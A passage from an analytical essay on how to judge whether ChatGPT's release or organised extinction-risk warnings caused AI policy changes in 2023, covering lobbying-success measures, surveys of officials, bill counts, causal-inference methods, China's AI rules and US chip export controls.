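Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, used it on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They asked Commission officials to identify the disputed issues, of which there were 112, and to place everyone's position on a scale from 0 to 100. This gave them positions for 1,043 lobbying actors. A group's success on an issue was

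|its position − the result without a new law| − |its position − the actual result|,

where the vertical bars mean the distance between two points. One dispute was about noise from car tyres. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no new limits, which was also what would happen without a law, so both were at 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100, and the final law came out at about 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25, or 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75, or −75.

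Overall, 65% of citizen groups gained from the final result, against 39% of business actors. Dür and colleagues call this success rather than influence, because the EU institutions might have reached the same results if nobody had lobbied. They attribute the gap largely to the Commission and citizen groups both wanting new regulation, while business mostly defended existing rules. They argue correctly that luck alone would not favour one type of group so consistently, but sharing the Commission's aims would. An environmental group that had not lobbied could therefore have scored just as well.

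The formula compares the actual result with what would have happened without a law. Measuring influence would require comparing the result with what would have happened without the group, which nobody can observe. The formula can also understate influence, because a group that loses ground may still have prevented something worse.

In *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall compared several ways of measuring lobbying success and found that the choice of measure affects the results.

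The pause letter shows how hard it is to interpret a match between a document's requests and later policy. Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who called for the letter's six-month halt kept to it, yet governments took up some of its listed policies within the year. A long list of requests is bound to match some later policy, so a match doesn't by itself show that the letter had an effect. The same caution applies to testimony by an official of the research organisation RAND, whose six recommendations were all captured in Biden's executive order, according to a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website.

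### Credit, blame and the claim that advocates "took over"

Another method is to ask people who was influential. Dür points out that the answers are often strategic. Groups exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against them. Their rivals may exaggerate it to create a backlash. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists complain about each other's power.

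People who discuss the warnings of 2023 have similar motives. The strongest claim that the warnings worked comes from a critic. Techdirt's *2023*, a recap of the year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, says that concern about extinction "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation". She blames effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, whose donors fund much of the work on extinction risk. A critic who holds the advocates responsible for the regulation can also blame them for its faults.

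Advocates agreed with their critics that they were winning. Weiss-Blatt quotes Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who said fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said the threat was "going mainstream". This is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because neither side was admitting anything inconvenient. The advocates also claimed success only in public debate, which is less than taking over regulation.

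Weiss-Blatt's evidence is mostly about money, publicity and access. She says effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on the field since 2014. She describes the two open letters and the coverage they received, and notes that Tegmark took part in a US Senate forum and that another advocate, Connor Leahy, spoke at the House of Lords. This evidence makes it more plausible that the advocates had influence, since people without money or access seldom do. But legislators alarmed by ChatGPT would probably have invited some of the same people anyway, and legislators often don't act on what invited speakers tell them.

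The claim that concern about extinction "took over" regulation, taken literally, fails a hoop test. If it were true, the year's main policies should have been mostly about extinction or similar catastrophes, but Biden's order also dealt with fraud, discrimination and workers' rights, and the deal on the AI Act banned social scoring. A more defensible claim is that the advocates were responsible for particular provisions. For each provision, Weiss-Blatt would need drafts from before and after the advocates' contact with officials, showing a change that follows the advocates' proposal. She would also need evidence that the change did not come from the officials' existing plans, their own reaction to ChatGPT, or company executives such as Hassabis. The recap cites press reports about Sunak's AI agenda and Biden's order, which are more useful than the funding totals because they concern particular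 decisions.

Kayser-Bril also thinks that talk of extinction had a large effect, but in the opposite direction. He argues that AI companies used it to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and so to weaken regulation. His evidence includes American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 that did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. This suggests that officials changed how they talked, but it is little evidence of who intended the change. It also can't settle whether the warnings led to strict rules, as Weiss-Blatt claims, or weak ones, as Kayser-Bril does. A draft that became stricter or weaker after officials heard the warnings would be much better evidence.

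A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt credited Tegmark with "successfully pushing the EU" to include general-purpose AI in the AI Act. This claim is more precise because it names a person and a provision, so we can check it against dated drafts. If a draft from before November 2022 already included general-purpose AI, the surge did not put it there, although Tegmark still might have, since advocates could also lobby before the surge.

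## Before-and-after comparisons and their limits

Documents are most useful for explaining a single decision. To find out how much officials and legislatures changed in general, researchers compare attitudes or activity before and after the surge. The difference equals the effect of the surge only if those attitudes or that activity would otherwise have stayed the same.

### The survey of local officials

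The best survey evidence on American officials comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The nonprofit CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 officials completed the survey, and in May and June 2023, a separate sample of 504 answered the same questions. The table shows the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

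| | Spring 2022 | May–June 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |

Samples of this size could differ by up to about six points by chance, so the overall rise is almost certainly real. Republicans made up slightly more of the second sample (59%, against 55%), which should have lowered support a little. The rise remained statistically significant after adjustment for party, age, education and other characteristics. The difference between the parties' rises was not statistically significant, so support may not really have risen more among Republicans than among Democrats.

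The officials' other answers changed less. Hatz and colleagues found no significant shift in what officials expected AI to do between 2025 and 2050. Although officials had become keener on regulation in general, their support for particular policies, such as a tax on robots or bias audits of hiring software, did not change significantly. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate shift in that support. Officials did become more pessimistic about the more distant future. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% negative, but a year later the figures were 22% and 55%.

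The cause is harder to identify. The researchers warn that they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences". The second wave began after the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, and overlapped with the release of the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. So the survey measures the combined effect of the chatbots, the warnings and anything else that happened that year.

The survey also cannot show that any individual official changed their mind, because the two samples were separate. A change in who is speaking can look like a change in opinion. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months and found that the discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, while the early enthusiasts mostly kept their views. Random sampling reduces this problem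 for the survey, but different sorts of officials may agree to answer questions about AI once it is famous.

Two waves also can't show whether support was already rising before 2022. That takes a longer series of measurements.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses many earlier measurements to estimate where things were heading. The researcher fixes the date of the event in advance, fits a line to the measurements before it, extends the line past that date and compares it with what happened. A single regression equation can do all of this:

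Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T) + error

Y is the outcome at time t, T is the date of the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. a is the starting level, b is the slope before the event, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. Without the event, the outcome would have continued along a + b·t, so the estimated effect at any later time t is c + d·(t − T).

In an invented example, the number of debates on AI that a parliament holds each month is rising by one a month. After a chatbot's release, the number jumps by 15 and then rises by three a month. The jump, c, is 15 and the change in the monthly rise, d, is 2, so six months after the release the estimated effect is 15 + 2 × 6, or 27 extra debates a month.

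Members of the US Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual collection of AI statistics from a Stanford University institute. The report says the increase was likely a response to growing public awareness and to the capabilities of systems such as ChatGPT. But the doubling is much less impressive given the earlier figures in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). Members proposed one such bill in 2015 and 134 in 2021, so the count fell by about a third in 2022 before doubling in 2023.

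How much of the rise the old trend would have supplied depends almost entirely on whether the line ends in 2021 or 2022:

| Straight line through | Projected bills in 2023 | Share of the rise from 88 to 181 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2021 | 178 | 97% |
| 2015 and 2022 | 100 | 13% |

There is a good argument for the higher projection. Each Congress lasts two years, and members introduce more bills in the first. In the data behind *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016), about 64% of bills date from the first year. The years 2015, 2021 and 2023 were all first years, while 2022 was a second year, so the line through 2021 compares first years with first years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) later revised the 2023 count down to 171, slightly below that line.

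Still, a line through two points is a crude trend, and growth may have been slowing. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* gives 149 mentions of AI in bills and congressional reports for the Congress of 2017–18 and 506 for the next one. The Congress after that had reached 295 by its halfway point, on course for about 590. If the number of bills was levelling off in the same way, the projection of 178 is too high. Members also proposed 221 bills in 2024, two and a half times as many as in 2022, the second year of the previous Congress. By then Congress was probably proposing far more bills than its earlier trend implied, though newer models had given it further reasons to act.

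So the surge probably added some bills in 2023, but it can't be credited with the whole doubling, which is measured from an unusually low year. Interest was already high before ChatGPT. In July 2022, *U.S. AI Policy Report Card* (Omaar 2022) described American policy discussion of AI as "at an all-time high".

Hearings show a much clearer break. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023. A straight line through the first two figures gives only about 21 for 2023. The surge, or something else at the same time, had a large effect on how much Congress talked about AI, but its effect on how many bills members wrote is less certain.

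### Why bills say little about laws

Congress passed nine AI-related bills in 2022 and only one in 2023. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI-related laws passed worldwide also fell, from 39 to 28, while mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose from 1,247 to 2,175.

A member of Congress can introduce a bill very easily. According to Government Technology, many bills fail in committee, and others are never mentioned again after they are filed. A member who wants to appear in touch with the news can introduce a bill in response to ChatGPT even if it has no chance of passing.

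Bill counts also lump together very different proposals. Bills introduced in 2023 would have trained federal managers in AI, banned deceptive AI content in election advertising and required an assessment of AI's biological risks. Only the last has much to do with catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI judged only two of the 28 AI-related laws that countries passed that year to be mainly about AI.

Counts of laws are also flawed. Congress often folds many small bills into one large one, such as the annual defence act, which counts as a single law. The count omits the most important American AI policy of 2023, Biden's executive order, because it was never a bill. Like the doubling of bills, the fall from nine laws to one is therefore poor evidence of how much the surge achieved.

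### Comparing countries

An interrupted time series cannot separate the effect of the event being studied from the effects of other events that happen at the same time. Difference-in-differences is meant to remove those other effects by using a comparison group that the event being studied did not affect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI bills rose from 10 to 30 in a country that went through the surge and from 8 to 14 in a similar country that did not. The researcher calculates each country's change and subtracts one from the other:

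(30 − 10) − (14 − 8) = 14

The surge produced an estimated 14 extra bills. This estimate assumes that both countries would have added the same number of bills without the surge, which statisticians call parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the two countries moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven.

Often no single country is similar enough. The synthetic control method builds a comparison out of several:

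1. Collect countries that the event did not affect.
2. Give each a weight, with no weight below zero and all of them adding up to one, so that the weighted average closely follows the affected country before the event.
3. Keep the weights fixed and continue the average past the date of the event.
4. Take the gap between the affected country and the average as the effect.
5. Repeat the exercise for each unaffected country, pretending that the event happened there. If gaps of the same size are common, the result may be chance.

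The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. They built a synthetic Basque Country by combining data from Catalonia and, to a lesser extent, Madrid. Income per person in the real Basque Country fell about ten percentage points behind that of the synthetic one.

Both methods need a place the event did not reach, and ChatGPT reached almost everywhere. The tweets that Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected came from 117 countries. Stanford HAI checked the 2023 proceedings of 80 legislatures and found mentions of AI in 48, on every continent. The other 32 would probably make a poor comparison group, because a legislature that never discussed AI even in 2023 was probably not on a parallel path to the US Congress or the European Parliament. China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, is a more interesting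 comparison, though its officials also knew about the chatbot.

Researchers could instead compare countries that had more exposure to the surge with those that had less, but this would show only the effect of the extra exposure. If the surge made every government somewhat more willing to regulate, the comparison would not measure that shared effect.

Governments also copy each other, and the more they do, the more a comparison between countries understates the surge's effect. Stanford HAI records that Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and that by May 2024 governments including Japan, France and Canada had pledged their own. It also lists the spread of policies between countries among the reasons for the growth in national AI strategies. In the invented example, suppose the second country copied four of its six new bills from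 the first. Without the surge it would have added only two, so the correct estimate is 20 − 2 = 18, not 14.

The possible causes, from ChatGPT's release to the extinction statement, arrived within six months, so annual figures can't separate them. A new Congress also convened in January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, and would have brought a wave of new bills anyway. A comparison with another country can separate these causes only if that country had some of them and lacked the others.

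### Theories that expect sudden jumps

All three methods assume that policy would have moved fairly smoothly without the surge. Political scientists who study how issues reach governments' agendas have long doubted that policy moves this way. Their theories predict long quiet periods and sudden jumps, which changes what we can infer about the cause of a jump.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. Occasionally all three are favourable at once, and a policy window opens. Advocates who have a solution ready attach it to a current problem before the window closes. If 2023 worked this way, the surge explains the timing of a policy, but much of its content came from people who had already drafted proposals. Without the surge, they might have had to wait for another window.

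The evidence from Congress is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* recounts that dozens of proposals relevant to generative AI were already before Congress when the press decided Congress was behind. Kingdon would expect such a stock of ready solutions. But the article also criticizes lawmakers for having "started from scratch" on AI while privacy, competition and social media bills struggled for attention. Evidently, an open policy window doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will use the proposals already available.

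Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a different explanation, called punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their account, a small circle of specialists usually controls a policy area, and institutions resist change even as problems grow. When outsiders take an interest, policy can change a great deal at once. If they are right, a jump after ChatGPT would owe much to pressure that had built up over years, and another trigger might have released it, as with Pleiku. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line is therefore the wrong way to estimate what would have happened without the surge, since policy might have jumped anyway in 2024 or 2025.

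Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) concentrates on triggers, which it calls focusing events. These are sudden, rare events, such as oil spills and earthquakes, that cause harm or at least suggest that greater harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn of at the same time. They give groups that want change an opening, but may lead to little if no organised group exploits them. Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event. The launch fits the definition imperfectly, because it was not a disaster and many users were delighted with the product. On Birkland's account, a policy may have needed both ChatGPT and the advocates, so asking which of them caused it may be a poor question.

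All three theories can be made to fit almost any jump after it has happened, so they are more useful for making predictions than for explaining. Congressional attention should have fallen back after 2023 if that year was a brief window, but it could have settled at a new level if the year was a punctuation of the kind Baumgartner and Jones describe. According to Stanford HAI, 102 witnesses testified at AI hearings in 2025, fewer than in 2023 but more than five times as many as in 2022. That fits a lasting shift better than a brief window, although more capable models kept arriving and each could have opened a new window.

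## Separating the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of extinction warnings

The effects of ChatGPT and of the extinction warnings are hard to separate because each strengthened the other. In February 2023, more than a month before the pause letter, the Australian politician Julian Hill gave a speech in parliament that ChatGPT had partly written. In the sections he wrote himself, he warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, posed risks that could be "disruptive, catastrophic and existential" (Taipei Times, 2023). *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swedish newspaper piece from the same month that accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, on the grounds that techniques like ChatGPT's were only a small step from AGI.

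ChatGPT gave both warnings a topical example and an audience that had tried it. But Hill's worry that an AGI's goals might not be "aligned" with ours came from researchers and campaigners who had been writing about the problem for years.

The pause letter had similarly mixed origins. It used GPT-4 as its benchmark, but *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the experts who signed it, reports that the Future of Life Institute had collected hundreds of signatures weeks before publication. GPT-4 came out a week or two before the letter, so the campaign probably began before most signatories could try GPT-4 but after they could try ChatGPT.

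### Sharing credit between two causes

The table gives invented chances that a government will, within two years, require AI developers to report their safety tests.

| | No organised warnings | Organised warnings |
|---|---|---|
| **No ChatGPT** | 5% | 10% |
| **ChatGPT** | 20% | 60% |

Without the warnings, the chance falls by 40 points, from 60% to 20%. Without ChatGPT, it falls by 50 points, to 10%. The two causes together add 55 points, and without either one, most of that increase disappears. The probability of necessity is 40/60, or 67%, for the warnings and 50/60, or 83%, for ChatGPT.

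The two losses add up to 90 points, more than the total of 55. ChatGPT alone adds 15 points and the warnings alone add 5, so if their effects were additive, both together would bring the chance to 25%. The other 35 points appear only when both causes are present, and each loss includes all 35. A campaigner who credits the warnings with 40 points and a technologist who credits ChatGPT with 50 can therefore both be right, but their claims can't be added together.

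If people want shares that do add up, they can use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive:

- ChatGPT: ((20 − 5) + (60 − 10)) / 2 = 32.5 points
- Warnings: ((10 − 5) + (60 − 20)) / 2 = 22.5 points

These shares add up to 55 because Shapley's method splits the 35 joint points equally. The equal split is a fairness convention, and history does not obviously support it. The 2023 letters came after ChatGPT, and adding the causes in that order gives ChatGPT 15 points and the warnings 40. But campaigners had warned about AI for years before ChatGPT, and adding the warnings first gives them 5 points and ChatGPT 50.

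Shapley shares also don't show whether one cause depended on the other for its effect. Suppose the chance of a policy were 50% with either cause alone, and still 5% with neither and 60% with both. Each cause's share would then be 27.5 points, not far from the shares above, but removing either one would lower the chance by only 10 points. The relevant figure for whether a policy would have come without the warnings is therefore the loss from removing them, not their share.

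Another weakness of the table is that it treats the two causes as independent. If an organised campaign had only a 30% chance of happening without ChatGPT, the chance of the duty without ChatGPT would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 5%, or 6.5%. Removing ChatGPT would then lower the chance of the duty by 53.5 percentage points, because it would usually remove the warnings too.

### Would regulation have come by default?

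For real policies, people disagree most about the chance that each would have been adopted with ChatGPT but without organised warnings. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the AI trends group Epoch, argued that this chance is high. He posted the piece on an effective altruism forum two days after Biden signed the executive order.

Barnett was criticising what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the expectation among many people worried about AI that society would ignore the danger until too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic of them, wrote in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm", meaning no event after which everybody would know it was time to act. Barnett responded by citing the executive order, the British summit, a congressional hearing and the heavy press coverage, all of which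 came while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. He inferred from their timing that they were prompted mainly by progress in language models, rather than by any special push from effective altruists.

Barnett expected this to continue. He reasoned that people think ahead, often listen to experts and naturally worry about AI killing everyone, and that AI would improve visibly over years rather than suddenly. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models. If he was right that some regulation would come anyway, advocates should spend their effort on making it good.

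His evidence is weaker than it looks. His list of signs that society was waking up also included the pause letter and the extinction statement. Organised advocates wrote both, so neither shows how society would react without advocates. Some of the experts officials listen to are also advocates. The timing of later events is consistent with either ChatGPT or the extinction warnings having caused them.

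Several commenters replied that the policies had not "just happened". They said that people in AI safety had worked hard for them, and that most of the recent successes would not have occurred otherwise. One argued that years of groundwork had made the arguments respectable, so Hinton and Bengio could more easily take them up in public. This is plausible and consistent with Hinton's account that models like GPT-4 changed his mind. But hard work, like lobbying records, is poor evidence of influence. Another commenter doubted that the political talk would lead to action, and asked how often it had done so in the past.

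Part of the disagreement is about timing. Barnett was forecasting more than a decade ahead, while his critics were talking about the previous few months. The warnings could have been necessary for a policy in October 2023 even if something similar would have come by 2035 without them. But Trump revoked Barnett's best example, the executive order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, which suggests that even if regulation arrives by default, it may not last.

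### China as a test

One commenter suggested checking the claim against China, where fear of extinction had less influence on policy. China had regulated AI three times by the end of 2023:

| Rules on | Draft published | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic content | January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
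| Generative AI | April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

The commenter dated the deepfake rules to January 2022, when regulators published the draft. The regulators issued the final version ten months later, five days before ChatGPT's release.

Neither ChatGPT nor the warnings of 2023 caused China's first two sets of rules. The third was probably a response to chatbots. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had launched one in March, and regulators published their draft on 11 April. By then the pause letter had been in the news for about two weeks, hardly enough time to prompt a national regulation. This is good evidence that a government can regulate chatbots quickly without organised warnings about extinction.

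China's generative AI rules are much weaker evidence about what Washington or London would have done without the extinction warnings. The Chinese government already controlled what people could publish, and a chatbot that writes whatever users ask for threatened that control. The rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that undermines state power. The US Constitution would prevent Congress from imposing similar rules.

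The Chinese rules also lack the provisions that advocates of catastrophic-risk policy most wanted. None of the three contains a compute threshold or requires a test for loss of control. A draft standard from October 2023 called for tests of model outputs, but it mainly concerned prohibited content. The commenter seems right to conclude that governments want to regulate AI whether or not anyone is worried about extinction, but that such worries appear to have influenced key parts of Biden's order, which would otherwise have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

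Another commenter objected that China was never free of these worries. A 2018 white paper from a Chinese standards institute said that the state must regulate and assess AI systems that affect human safety and "may constitute threats to humans". In 2019, a white paper from a national committee on security standards warned that autonomous algorithms could lead to "self-improvement". Chinese experts had therefore considered loss of control before ChatGPT, which weakens the comparison.

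But the white papers weaken the comparison only a little. A passage in a technical paper is not a public campaign, and a threat to humans could mean something as ordinary as a faulty self-driving car. If fear of losing control had driven the rules, the rules should have mentioned it. A bigger problem is probably that Chinese officials could read Western news about the warnings, just as they could read about ChatGPT.

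### What people wrote and said

Texts from the period can show how much of the new attention went to extinction. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Two people independently classified 400 sentences that used words of danger or risk, half from each period. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds.

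Most of that increase came from specific misuses, such as fraud. Vague or unspecified threats also became more common, rising from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these sentences probably reflect the organised warnings. The period after ChatGPT also includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, as it does in the survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues. The period studied here ends one day after the extinction statement, so it contains almost none of the coverage that followed.

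Bruinsma and colleagues separated the two kinds of risk more directly. They searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion pieces that mentioned AI, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics classified each piece by its main argument:

- 11 were about long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential threats.
- 31 were about short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition.
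- 32 did not make risk part of their main argument.

The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, mostly because of pieces about short-term risks. Academics wrote most of the eleven pieces about long-term risk, including four by one mathematician, and politicians wrote none. One might have expected more pieces about long-term risk, since Max Tegmark, who started the pause letter, is a well-known Swede. The sample is small and only one person seems to have classified each piece, so the exact split is uncertain. But Bruinsma and colleagues would have had to misclassify many pieces if extinction had in fact dominated the debate.

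News coverage in other countries was similar. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered failures and limits of AI systems. The last category includes both extinction and chatbots with weak safeguards, so extinction's share must be lower than 20%. Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about catastrophe and left-leaning ones about unreliability. The paper did not compare the periods before and after ChatGPT, so its figures don't show how coverage changed.

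Legislators also talked mostly about AI issues other than extinction. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Talk of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Each legislature kept its own priorities, such as defence in the United States and economic innovation in Singapore.

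ChatGPT may have changed the European Parliament's workload more than its thinking about AI. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives about AI in Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that ChatGPT left them largely unchanged, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, a German internet research institute unconnected with the Center for AI Safety. Members kept describing AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. That narrative is so broad that it could easily have stayed the same even as lawmakers added new duties for general-purpose AI, so its stability is not strong evidence that the surge had no effect on the law.

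Warnings about extinction therefore probably didn't produce most of the new attention. They could still have changed particular policies, because advocates can influence a clause by persuading a few officials. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, notes that before the Bletchley summit, existential risk had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the President's lectern in the European Parliament.

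### Experiments on legislators and the public

Experiments avoid the problem of simultaneous causes because researchers decide who hears what. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information, and the control message only introduced the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by recording who clicked links to further material or signed up for a webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, so the two worked about equally well. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economic competition.

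Schiff and Schiff ran the experiment in late 2021, as they explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). One of their stories was about competition with China and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators were therefore willing to pay attention to AI a year before ChatGPT, if someone brought them a good story. But their clicks don't show how they would have voted, and the experiment did not test whether a story about extinction would have done any better.

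*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect of extinction warnings, though on the public rather than policymakers. Its three experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious these outcomes were.

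Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

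This is good evidence against one version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. It is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's claim that it distracted politicians, because a legislature has limited time even if a person can worry about two things at once. The control group had also lived through a year of headlines about extinction by then, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines, not the first warnings.

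The effect of a warning may depend as much on who delivers it as on what it says. *AI X-risk in the News*, which reports surveys of people before and after they saw coverage of extinction risk, suggests that items from outlets such as CNN and *The Economist* raised awareness more than items from Fox News. More than 80% of participants trusted CNN and *The Economist* to some degree, compared with 55–62% for Fox. Several of the more effective items also featured professors or well-known people. If so, Hinton's reputation may have made the 2023 warnings much more effective, and amazement at ChatGPT would not have been a substitute for it.

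### Judging a policy by its content

The content of a policy clause can suggest whether ChatGPT or the extinction warnings led to it, which measures of attention cannot show. Compute thresholds, clauses about loss of control, and tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon ("uplift" tests) point to catastrophic-risk advocacy. Chatbot labels, copyright duties and deepfake rules are more likely responses to what people had seen the products do.

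A single clause on loss of control can be fairly strong evidence that extinction warnings influenced an AI law, while a law full of product rules is weak evidence that they had no effect. Suppose 30% of AI laws would contain a clause on loss of control if the drafters had heeded the warnings, and 3% if they had not. Finding one is then ten times as probable if they had. If 60% of laws would require labels on chatbots in the first case and 50% in the second, finding that requirement is almost no evidence either way.

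The test works badly for measures that serve both purposes. An essay in Time recommended independent audits because they had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might later catch AI systems that escape human control. Accident reporting and pre-release testing also serve both purposes. Even with a compute threshold, officials might only have wanted something easy to measure, and security agencies had feared biological weapons long before ChatGPT. Tracing a particular threshold to its origin requires the policy's drafting history.

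A policy's content can also lead readers to credit the wrong product for it. Chinese regulators issued their rules on labelling synthetic content before ChatGPT came out. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had reached the public by the summer of 2022, and Ryazanov and colleagues think coverage of AI images was already growing then. A copyright duty from late 2023 may therefore have more to do with image generators than with ChatGPT.

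A bigger difficulty is that a policy's content shows where an idea came from, but not why a government adopted it. Advocates might have written a compute threshold that no minister would have considered until constituents started asking about ChatGPT. In the invented table, that is the difference between a 10% chance and a 60% chance. The clause would look like the work of advocates alone, but removing ChatGPT would reduce its chance of adoption more than removing the warnings would.

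The warnings could also have affected clauses that never mention catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that its extinction statement deliberately avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", as CJR's *Q&A* (2023) reports, so a minister alarmed by it could have responded with almost any kind of AI policy. The pause letter also drew deeply felt criticism from people who work on AI policy, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues published a reply that called for attention to concrete harms such as bias. If that reply reached legislators who would otherwise have ignored bias, the warnings about extinction could have led indirectly to a clause against discrimination.

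## US export controls on AI chips

The first US controls on AI chips came too early for the surge to have caused them. The Commerce Department issued its rule on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Wire China, a business magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, reports that staff were told to start work on controls as early as the presidential transition of 2020–21. The plan first covered chipmaking machines, and staff later extended it to AI chips. President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022.

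The 2023 surge could not have caused the 2022 rule, which came before it. But some people were already worried about AI risk, including some in the White House, and they may have influenced the rule. The surge may also have changed later versions of the rule.

### The rule and its stated reasons

The rule required a licence to sell China any chip above a certain performance threshold, and officials would normally refuse one. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that month, explains that the rule covered only chips that were both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data speed condition targeted chips for the data centres that train large AI models, and left China free to buy powerful chips for games consoles. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before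 helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. The bureau treated AI as a way to strengthen the Chinese army and police. Its explanation of the background does not mention accidents, loss of control or extinction.

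That omission is only weak evidence about motives. Export rules are based on national security and foreign policy, so officials would probably have given military reasons even if they also feared AI itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the omission was 95% if officials cared only about China and 80% if they had both concerns. The omission would then be only 1.2 times as likely under the first explanation.

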